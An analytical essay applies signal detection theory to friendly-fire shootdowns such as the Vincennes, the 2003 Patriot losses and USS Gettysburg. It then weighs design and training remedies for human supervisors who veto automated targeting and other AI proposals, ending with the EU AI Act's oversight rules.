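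The misreading also shaped the first public account. Crowe initially said that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found instead that the plane was climbing and had stayed inside the corridor.

### When the software was wrong

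In the Patriot shootdowns, the system classified one friendly aircraft as a missile that homes on radar and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board. The crews had little evidence to contradict these classifications. The British defence ministry's account of the Tornado's loss, quoted in The Register (2004), described "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The troops lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado, and the aircraft's IFF had failed.

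Patriot batteries were also isolated. The Defense Science Board found that a battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and even this link was sometimes weak. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) called for better ways for air defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft. A pilot's reply by radio would have been excellent independent evidence that the target was not a ballistic missile.

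The briefing also reported that some of the skills Patriot officers needed to track aircraft had declined after 12 years in which the Army trained them mainly to fight ballistic missiles. That would lower sensitivity. The training probably also shifted the criterion, because a crew that has practised almost entirely against missiles will expect a missile. The two shootdowns can't show how much each change contributed.

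The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly-fire incident involving the Patriot, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### People checking people

Friendly fire also happens without an automated classifier. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people. The fighters had queried the helicopters electronically and received no friendly reply. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters and identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. The second pilot was supposed to confirm this but reported only that he could see two helicopters. Controllers on an AWACS radar plane, who had information about the Black Hawks' flight, did not intervene.

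The second pilot could have checked the identification independently, since he saw the helicopters himself, but he had already heard the lead pilot call them Hinds, and a fast pass gave him little chance to form a different opinion. The controllers had separate evidence and didn't use it. People who favour certifying weapons can fairly cite this case to show that misidentification also happens without the software. The case also shows the risk of relying on a second person to catch the first one's error.

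On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority found that the unit's crew had moved it without realigning it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's airport but seemed to come from a different direction, and the operator took it for an incoming missile. He tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message didn't get through, and he fired without the approval that procedure required.

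The misalignment reduced the operator's sensitivity, and the expectation of an attack made him more willing to fire. The procedure required consent, so he should have held fire when the message failed, but the unit could physically fire without permission. A consent rule protects an airliner from a mistaken operator only if the operator obeys it or the weapon cannot fire without consent. This account comes from a government investigating its own forces, and Canadian analysts later criticised it for failing to explain decisions made higher up, including the decision to keep the airspace open.

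### USS Gettysburg

The fullest recent record concerns the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. According to a Marine Corps Times timeline drawn from the Navy's investigation, the two crew members of one jet saw the first missile turn towards them and ejected before it destroyed the jet. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

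The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown". The crew in the combat information center concluded that they were cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). In the Patriot shootdowns, the software supplied the false label, but on the Gettysburg the crew did so after the equipment failed to identify the jets.

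A new team took over the watch while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the team didn't know the IFF system had malfunctioned. The system had been failing intermittently for some time. Sailors described several kinds of fault, including stale data on the screen, but these weren't properly reported up the chain of command, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

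The fault lowered sensitivity by making friendly jets look more like missiles. The crew didn't know about the fault, so it also gave too much weight to silence. Suppose one unknown contact in five is a missile and the rest are friendly jets, missiles never reply, and a working IFF fails to get a reply from only 1% of friendly jets. Silence is then 100 times as common from a missile as from a friendly jet, and a silent contact has a 96% chance of being a missile. If the fault loses half of the friendly replies, silence is only twice as common from a missile, and the chance falls to 33%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still act on the 96% figure. In effect, its criterion for a veto is much too strict.

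The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar on an early-warning plane overhead also had problems. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down that evening from about six o'clock until just after nine. These gaps all reduced sensitivity and left the crew with fewer independent ways to discover that the IFF was wrong.

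The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The ship hadn't taken part in planning that night's strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen, and members of the watch team didn't understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. A team that knew the plan could have recognised a contact flying the expected route at the expected time. Without that knowledge, the team had lower sensitivity, which repairing the equipment would not have fixed.

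The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an official who said that the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident. These attacks were a good reason to think the next unknown contact was hostile, so some shift in the criterion was sensible. But observers on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, which removed the main innocent explanation for a contact heading towards the carrier.

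Telling the new watch about the broken IFF was necessary, but it might not have saved the jet. Even a crew that knew about the fault would still have judged a silent contact 95% likely to be a missile if they had thought nine in ten unknown contacts were missiles, instead of one in five.

**Evidence that didn't reach the captain.** Investigators nevertheless concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They blamed a failure of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. The group as a whole could tell the jets from missiles better than the captain could, so his sensitivity depended partly on whether others spoke up.

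Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described possible examples in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so these details remain unconfirmed. By his account, one operator on the Gettysburg received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar track. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act. Eyer also reports that the ships were under orders to shoot anything they couldn't positively identify as friendly. Such an order sets the firing criterion in advance and endangers friendly aircraft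 whenever their IFF replies are lost.

At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the crew had taken for a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the strike group, did not order a halt for almost five minutes.

Poor sensitivity can't easily explain this delay, since a radio call from the target is very clear evidence. People may have applied an extremely strict criterion for overruling the ship in charge of air defence. The strike group used what Eyer calls "command by negation", a form of override, so hesitation let the attack continue. Confusion may also have caused the delay, which would make it more like a lapse than a considered decision to wait. The War Zone reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire, so part of the problem may have been a failure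 to act on orders or warnings that others gave.

To prevent the second shot, the order would have had to come in less than a minute, because the shots were only about a minute apart and someone first had to realise what the first missile was. Investigators still concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped it. If every shot had required the admiral's consent, the same hesitation would have protected the jets, but the requirement could also have delayed the defence against the real missiles that night.

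Official accounts differ on how much the equipment contributed. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists inadequate joint training, weak backup and poor cohesion, and doesn't mention the IFF. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem involved software and affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The crew made the final identification using a display that lacked information it should have shown.

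### The Iran war's losses and a new official term

Less is known about two incidents in 2026. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all the crew survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Congressional Research Service data also list all three as friendly-fire losses, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026).

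The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the initial reports, wrote that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the American jets soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Central Command would not comment on this account while it was investigating.

If the newspaper's account is right, a person made the identification, and the recent drones may have shifted his criterion. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, but according to The Aviationist, Western procedures call for a pilot to look at a target when other methods can't identify it, so a failed IFF reply alone wouldn't explain the shots. If one pilot shot down three jets in quick succession, that would be closer to one misidentification than to three independent ones, because the belief that led to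 the first shot would probably lead to the next two.

On 4 December, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. The pilot survived. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). An unnamed official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (The Daily News, 2026, *'Incorrect targeting' cited in US jet crash*). Slayton says it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. The military has not named the other aircraft or explained the error, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether sensitivity, the criterion or something else was at fault. Nothing disclosed about either incident indicates that an autonomous system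 chose the target.

Two days after the F-16 went down, the Pentagon retired the term "friendly fire". *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying there was nothing friendly about it. The new term, "incorrect targeting", will describe "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units".

The new words sound broader than their definition. Most people would call an attack on a misidentified school incorrect targeting, but the definition covers only American and allied forces. It also requires an engagement, so it may exclude cases in which a crew targeted a friendly aircraft but did not fire on it. If the Pentagon counts incidents this way, its totals will leave out civilian victims and many of the errors that supervisors catch.

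### People who held back

The most famous case of restraint involved a warning system rather than a weapon. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Petrov had evidence beyond the satellite data. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Suppose one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, while half of the system's false alarms would show five. A report of five missiles would then multiply the odds that the alarm was false by 50. Petrov could judge the warning without better sensors because he knew something about how a nuclear war would probably start.

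Petrov's success doesn't establish that he had high sensitivity. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision that night, but would also have dismissed a real attack. We would need to know how Petrov responded to real launches to tell whether he was such an officer, and there were none.

The third jet near the Gettysburg is harder to interpret. Someone on the ship may have recognised it as friendly, which would count as a hit in the signal detection sense. Alternatively, the crew may have stopped firing at everything once the radio calls got through, or the jet may have landed before the ship was ready to shoot. All three explanations fit the outcome, but only recognition would be evidence that the crew could distinguish this jet from a missile.

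Even the second jet is hard to score. The Washington Times reports that the missile deactivated before impact, while the jet's crew said they saw its rocket motor burn out before it passed behind them. Deliberately disabling the missile from the ship would count as a late but successful veto, but if the missile simply failed to reach the jet, the supervisor missed the error and the crew was lucky.

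If the spared jet counts as a successful veto and the other two as misses, the hit rate is one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%. Even that range is too narrow, because the same crew made all three decisions within minutes, under the same false beliefs.

### What investigators do not get to see

Military investigations usually begin after something has been destroyed. The public learned about the second and third jets because the Gettysburg had destroyed the first one. According to Task & Purpose, Central Command's first statement still mentioned only the lost jet. If both missiles had missed, the Navy might still have investigated, but the public would have been much less likely to hear about it.

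Successful vetoes leave even less evidence. The Register quotes a witness to the Patriot's problems in 2003 who remembered a technician from Raytheon, its manufacturer, running through the door and shouting "Don't shoot!" If he prevented a wrong engagement, his warning counts as a hit. But analysts can't determine from such an anecdote how many other times somebody shouted a warning, or how many times a warning stopped an attack on a real missile.

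The missing cases also make it hard to identify causes. The Gettysburg's IFF had malfunctioned repeatedly without leading to a shootdown, so the IFF trouble in several of these incidents doesn't establish that it is a leading cause of friendly fire. Suppose investigators find IFF faults in nine shootdowns out of ten. If crews have such faults on 80% of combat nights, the faults are hardly more common in shootdowns than at other times, but if crews have them on only 5% of nights, they are 18 times as common in shootdowns. The accident reports would be the same in both situations.

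The same caution applies to the finding that the crew spent only seven of 45 days with the strike group. Unfamiliarity with the group plausibly reduced the crew's sensitivity, and investigators who interviewed the crew had good reasons to think so. But estimating how much it mattered would require comparing the ship with other escorts, because some may have spent just as little time with their groups and handled returning jets safely.

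Investigators also use different standards to judge the person who fired. Crowe asked what a prudent captain would have done given what the Vincennes captain believed, much of which was wrong, and saw no responsible alternative to firing. The Gettysburg investigators judged that ship's captain against "the totality of information available" to him and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". In signal detection terms, Crowe took the captain's poor evidence as given and asked whether his criterion was sensible. The Gettysburg investigators also held the captain responsible for failing to get better evidence. Whether investigators blame a supervisor is therefore a poor measure of how well the supervisor performed.

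Knowing the outcome makes that judgment even harder. A friendly symbol that appeared for a few seconds looks like an obvious warning to someone who already knows that the target was a friendly jet. Investigators could test how obvious it was by mixing the recordings with others from real missile attacks and asking experienced crews who don't know what happened to identify the contacts. If most crews made the same mistake, the error would be due mainly to the evidence.

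### Counting the errors that crews stop

To estimate a hit rate, armed forces would have to count near misses as carefully as losses. They could begin with the data that ships and batteries already record. Investigators used recordings from the Vincennes to establish that the airliner was climbing when several of the crew believed otherwise. After every deployment, not just after accidents, analysts could compare each contact that the crew or the software had labelled hostile with the flight records of friendly and civilian aircraft, and list the labels that were wrong.

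For each wrong label, they would then need to know how far the attack got and who stopped it. An attack that fails because the target flies out of range or the missile misses isn't a successful veto. A case in which a person rejected the software's label tests the human veto directly. If one sailor corrected another's label, the case tests how well the crew checks itself, which may not predict how well the same people would check a machine.

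Investigators would also have to agree on when a wrong label becomes a proposed engagement. Suppose a ship's crew mislabels 100 friendly aircraft in a year and corrects 97 of the labels before anyone assigns a weapon. It assigns weapons to the other three, then spares one and fires at two. The crew stopped 98% of its errors if the count starts at the first label, but only 33% if it starts when a weapon is assigned. The second figure is closer to what a last-moment veto adds, because the first covers the whole identification process.

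Recordings will miss some cases, because data are lost and nobody can identify every aircraft afterwards. Confidential reports from crews could fill some of the gaps. Comparing the two lists can also give an estimate of the total number of near misses, including those on neither list. If crews report 30 stopped misidentifications, the recordings show 40, and 20 appear on both lists, then the crews reported half of those in the recordings. Assuming they reported half of all such cases, the total is about 60. With three wrong engagements that went ahead in the same period, the hit rate would be 60 out of 63, or 95%.

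The estimate assumes the two lists are independent. If dramatic near misses are more likely both to be reported and to show up clearly in the recordings, the lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the true total will be higher than 60. To get the false veto rate, analysts would also have to count how often crews held fire on real missiles and hostile aircraft.

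## Whether design and training can make the veto work

Remedies for missed misidentifications work in different ways. A better display can raise the supervisor's sensitivity, a warning is meant to shift the criterion, and a filter that passes on only doubtful cases changes both the base rate and the time available for each check. Most of the evidence comes from airports and laboratories, with little from weapons crews.

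| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Planting known errors | Apparent base rate, and so the criterion | Laboratories and working airport checkpoints |
| Consent instead of override | What happens if the supervisor does nothing | Patriot batteries in Iraq |
| Showing the machine's confidence | Sensitivity | Online experiments |
| Sending only doubtful cases to a person | Base rate and time | Calculation |
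| A second reviewer | Sensitivity, if the evidence is separate | Laboratory searches |
| Warnings | Criterion | Laboratory and online experiments |
| Training on the machine's failures | Sensitivity and criterion | Army operational tests |

### Planting errors on purpose

Airport screeners have much the same problem as a weapon's supervisor, because real bombs almost never turn up. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software planted it. A missile battery's software could similarly insert simulated tracks of friendly aircraft, labeled as hostile.

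Planting makes errors seem more common, which should loosen the criterion. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search 1,000 X-rayed bags, 2% of which held a target. Ten bursts of 40 extra bags, half of them with targets, interrupted the search, and people got feedback only during the bursts. They then did as well on the rare targets as on the common ones, but they also raised more false alarms, so d′ stayed about the same. In two later studies, one of cervical-cancer screeners and one of airport screeners, bursts also raised d′.

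Chen and Howe planted more targets, enough to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. They compared this with the Australian breast-screening system, in which two people read each image and a third settles disagreements, and kept the workload the same. In the more realistic of two experiments, volunteers looked for fuzzy discs that stood in for tumours. Planting seemed to raise hits, but it nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%, and d′ hardly changed. Telling the volunteers about the planted targets did not prevent this shift towards reporting targets. Planting was still about as good as a second reader at separating tumours from noise, but only 13 people read the planted images, too few to rule out a modest difference.

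Becker and colleagues had more success with targets that were easy to recognise. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters while a camera tracked their eyes. Planted targets raised the hit rate from 68% to 76% without a significant change in false alarms. The students looked at no more of each display than before, but they looked first at items resembling the most frequently planted target. Becker and colleagues had concluded from their earlier experiments that planting targets improves sensitivity. False alarms were so rare in those experiments that a looser criterion could have gone undetected, but the eye movements are separate evidence that the search itself improved.

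However, planting targets did not improve detection of a type of target that was never planted, so a crew would need planted examples of every kind of misidentification.

Planting errors can also make a good supervisor worse. Adding 100 planted errors to 1,000 real proposals, ten of them wrong, raises the apparent base rate from 1% to 10%. A supervisor with a d′ of 2, who counts a wrong strike as 20 times as bad as a false veto, would ideally respond to the true 1% rate by stopping 5.8 of the real errors and 36 right engagements. If the same supervisor believed the rate was 10%, they would stop 9.2 real errors and 271 right engagements. Stopping 3.4 more errors would justify 68 more false vetoes, but the supervisor would make 235 more. Planting errors is therefore a remedy for supervisors who veto too seldom or have stopped paying attention, and armed forces would need to know that they had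 such supervisors before using it.

Planted images can also be used to test screeners. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests on average. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average would pass about 85%.

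The scores overstate how well screeners find real threats, because planted images are easier to spot on average. Each screener had to see about 100 planted images before the scores were reliable enough for comparing groups, and about 200 for decisions about an individual. The airport's system recorded no usable false alarm rate, so nobody could calculate d′. Since all the screeners saw planted images, the data can't show whether planting made them better at finding real threats.

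### Requiring consent

If a weapon needs a supervisor's consent to fire, it holds fire when a distracted supervisor doesn't respond. Commanders in Iraq tried something similar between the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Hawley writes that after the Tornado was lost, batteries kept their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. The commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

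Then interference caused the software to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile at the predicted location, and its seeker locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

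The same order prepared the launchers and authorised the shot, and the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Consent can protect people only if the supervisor gives it through a separate action that does nothing else and applies to one particular track. The loss of Flight PS752 shows that the weapon must also be physically unable to fire without that consent.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so there was no chance to see what harm waiting for approval might cause.

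None of this improves the supervisor's judgment, and the Tomahawk experiment suggests that judgment can get worse when the supervisor only approves a computer's choices. To compare the two arrangements fairly, researchers would give the same crews the same simulated tracks under each and score every unanswered proposal by what the weapon would have done without a reply.

### Showing the machine's doubts

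A machine's confidence score helps the supervisor only if it tends to be lower when the machine is wrong. This is different from calibration, which means the scores match the machine's average accuracy. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for finding its errors.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much it helps people when an AI's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the experiment, 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was most common. They could then change their answer after seeing an AI assistant's answer and confidence. Li and Steyvers built five assistants and measured the quality of each one's scores by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a right answer has a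 higher score than a wrong one.

| Assistant's accuracy | Area under the curve | People's accuracy alone | People's accuracy with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The assistant in the last row was less accurate than the others, but it helped people more than three of the others did because people could tell when to ignore it. Li and Steyvers give a formula for an ideal user whose own accuracy never varies. It predicts about 82% for the fourth row and 78% for the fifth, so people used the best scores almost as well as possible.

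The score gives a supervisor a second source of evidence that the machine is wrong. Its area under the ROC curve, 0.89, corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7. If the supervisor's own evidence had a d′ of 2 and the score were independent of it, the ideal combination of the two would have a d′ of 2.6. The supervisor could then stop 95% of wrong engagements instead of 84%, while still vetoing 16% of correct ones.

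That is probably optimistic. The assistants in the experiment were wrong at least a third of the time, and participants learned the right answer after every trial, so they had plenty of practice at judging the scores. A weapon's crew would see few errors and might never learn which identifications were wrong. Li and Steyvers also found that the quality of confidence scores varied widely among existing language models, and that more accurate models didn't always have better scores. Buyers of a targeting classifier would therefore have to test its scores separately from its accuracy. Recalibrating the scores can correct general overconfidence but doesn't usually make them better at picking out errors.

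The layout of the screen can also affect how many errors people catch. In *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022) had 187 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from five CVs, with the original CV still on the screen. Participants who saw coloured lines linking each detail to its source, along with the AI's certainty, caught 93% of the errors, compared with 88% for the others.

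People caught 94% of the errors when the AI made 20 and 88% when it made only five. Showing the details in small batches instead of all at once raised the catch rate from 84% to 91% when there were five errors, but didn't help when there were 20.

The experiment favored the certainty display because the AI showed low certainty whenever it was wrong. It also measured only the errors people caught, not the correct details they rejected, so the extra catches could have come from higher sensitivity or a looser criterion. The group's later paper, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), reports two more online experiments, in which both the information people received beforehand and the design of the display significantly affected how well they detected errors. A clearer layout would probably help a missile crew less, because a CV gives the checker the right answer to compare against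 and a radar screen rarely does.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

The machine's confidence can also determine which engagements a person reviews. Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 engagements, ten of them wrong, and flags the 100 with the lowest confidence, which contain eight of the errors. The base rate of errors is then 8% among the flagged cases and about 0.2% among the other 900. The table shows how an ideal supervisor would do, again with a d′ of 2 and with a wrong strike counting as 20 false vetoes.

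| | Reviews all 1,000, without flags | Reviews only the flagged 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Right engagements stopped | 36 | 22 |
| Errors that get through | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Reviewing only the flagged tenth of cases gives better results because a flag is evidence of error. The supervisor can also spend ten times as long on each case, a benefit that is not included in the table.

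The drawback is that nobody reviews the two errors the machine was confident about, and these now make up most of the errors that get through. If this supervisor also reviewed the other 900 cases, they would catch only about 0.6 of the two errors on average, because errors are so rare among those cases that the supervisor should seldom veto. A supervisor with a good camera and a d′ of 3 would catch about 1.4. The drawback is therefore greatest when the supervisor has the best evidence of their own.

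These averages could also hide a much worse failure. If the software has learned to classify one kind of civilian lorry as a missile launcher with high confidence, every attack on such a lorry bypasses the supervisor. Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged cases would prevent few of those attacks, but it might reveal the pattern.

The machine's confidence scores would need an area under the curve of about 0.94 for the most doubtful 10% of cases to contain 80% of its errors. At 0.89 that flagged group would contain about 66% of the errors, and at 0.76 only 38%. If the supervisor gets no extra time per case, the flagged group must contain about two-thirds of the errors for selective review to catch as many as reviewing every case would.

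People could also choose the doubtful cases themselves. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which participants picked the item that most resembled the target instead of judging whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva asked participants whether the item they had picked was a target. A commander could use this method for planned strikes, but not for a missile battery, which couldn't hold a batch back for review. Reviewers would name the most doubtful target in each batch of 20, and the commander would get a new picture of it. The reviewers would never have to decide whether a target was doubtful enough to need one.

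### A second reviewer

How much a second reviewer helps depends partly on the rule for combining the two opinions. The table below assumes that every reviewer has the 84% and 16% rates and that reviewers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Wrong engagements stopped | Right engagements stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 84% | 16% |
| Two reviewers, either can veto | 97% | 29% |
| Two reviewers, both must veto | 71% | 3% |
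| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 93% | 7% |

Letting either reviewer veto mostly loosens the pair's criterion, and requiring both to agree tightens it. The three-reviewer rule is clearly better than one reviewer on both counts, but it takes longer, and the first two reviewers would disagree about 27% of the time. If all the reviewers made the same errors, every row would match the first.

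Reviewers who see the same picture seem to share errors. Chen and Howe cite a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which a second reader added little, because when one person missed a target the other usually did too. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a simulated mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers, and an experiment in which misses fell when each person looked for a different type of target. A battery could divide the work similarly, with one person checking for friendly jets labelled as missiles and another for tracks that interference might have created.

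The reviewers added in these experiments had no separate sensor. A reviewer with one should make errors that are more independent, so the results probably understate what such a reviewer could add. But the controllers who failed to stop the attack on the Black Hawks had separate information, so this reviewer would also need the authority to stop an attack and practice in using it.

### Warning people that the machine can be wrong

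A warning is the easiest remedy to implement, but it can backfire. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified images, first alone and later with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, became much less accurate for a while, and then recovered. Everyone knew that the AI could make errors, but half were also told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

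The advice raised d′ by 0.85 for the cautious group and 0.89 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. When the advice was right, the cautious group gained about 0.13 less from it, and this difference was more reliable. When the advice was wrong, caution helped by only 0.07, and the true effect could easily be zero. The instruction seems to have made people a little more sceptical of good advice without helping them recognise bad advice.

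Vicente and Matute got a better result in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In experiments with a medical setting, they told people what percentage of an AI's recommendations were wrong, and found that emphasising the risk of error reduced the influence of the AI's bias on people's decisions. The results may differ because people can judge from a figure how far to move the criterion, as they seem to have done in the rifle-aid experiment, but can't judge this from a general call for caution.

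If a weapon is wrong in 1% of its proposals, accurately warning the supervisor of that error rate mostly gives them a reason to approve. It would be more useful to tell them when the errors happen, for example that the software mistakes jets for missiles when the jets descend steeply towards the battery. The supervisor would then know what evidence to check.

### Retraining after an accident

Both the US Army and the US Navy changed their training after shooting down friendly aircraft. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change after 2003 was accepting that the Patriot isn't always right. The Army also increased oversight of the decision to fire and trained crews on incidents like those of 2003. Instructors taught crews to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. Knowing that the system can fail should loosen a criterion that had been too strict. Querying it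 can raise sensitivity, but only if the reply contains evidence beyond the original label.

When Hawley wrote in 2017, training had not become much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they were fully proficient. During operational tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for. Those tests are the most realistic evidence on any of these remedies, and the results are discouraging. But Hawley doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many errors crews caught, so the retraining may have reduced misses without eliminating them.

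Hawley proposes giving crews long, hands-on practice with hard cases instead of drills they can pass by following a procedure. This would take years of a soldier's career, and he doubts even that would be enough.

After the Gettysburg incident in 2024, the Navy worked on both its IFF software and its crew training. More reliable IFF replies should raise a crew's sensitivity and reduce the number of friendly jets that look hostile. A Navy official told The War Zone that the service had also begun 15 initiatives across its combat training organisation. Officials described the money and effort they had put in, but gave no figures on whether crews now misidentify fewer aircraft.

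The Navy could compare the old and new training by putting crews trained each way through the same simulated attacks. Some of the attacks should include a fault that neither group has seen, since crews trained on the Gettysburg incident will look for a broken IFF.

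## What this implies for human approval of other AI systems

Many doctors, loan officers and programmers now have a job like the supervisor's, in which an AI system proposes something and they decide whether it goes ahead. Langer and colleagues treat the machine's error as the signal in all such work, and count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. They sort the influences on sensitivity and the criterion into features of the task, the system and the person. The table gives examples of each from research on weapons, baggage screening and aided decisions.

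| | Changes sensitivity | Moves the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Time for each check | How rare errors are and what each mistake costs |
| System | Evidence the software did not use, or confidence scores that fall when it is wrong | A stated error rate |
| Person | Practice with the machine's known failures | Instructions about how readily to object |

Unfairness is harder to score than inaccuracy because, as Langer and colleagues point out, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a bank's software refuses loans to 40% of men and 60% of women. It fails a standard that requires equal refusal rates, but it may pass one that requires men and women who would repay to have the same chance of a loan. If a reviewer applies one standard and an auditor scores the reviewer by the other, the reviewer will get a low d′ even without overlooking anything.

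A reviewer who sees one application at a time also has little chance of noticing the gap. Reliably detecting a difference between 40% and 60% takes about 100 decisions per group, so this check should be done by someone who can see the totals.

Overall accuracy can hide how an AI's advice affects the reviewer. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), analysts who start from an AI's recommendation judge the recommendation and the case together, which changes how much evidence they require. Two groups of analysts can therefore be right equally often but make different mistakes. For example, a hospital that compared only the accuracy of two groups reading scans would not learn which group missed more tumours.

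### What European rules expect of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including software for hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act exempts purely military systems. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals, explains that the staff who oversee a system must recognise unreliable outputs and have the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off.

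The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to cover stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment postponing it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. It will apply to AI embedded in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

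The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers must make overseers aware of automation bias, and deployers must choose people with the necessary skills. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) questions this division because the deployer controls many causes of the bias. For example, a software company can improve the display, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour and how late in a shift they read them.

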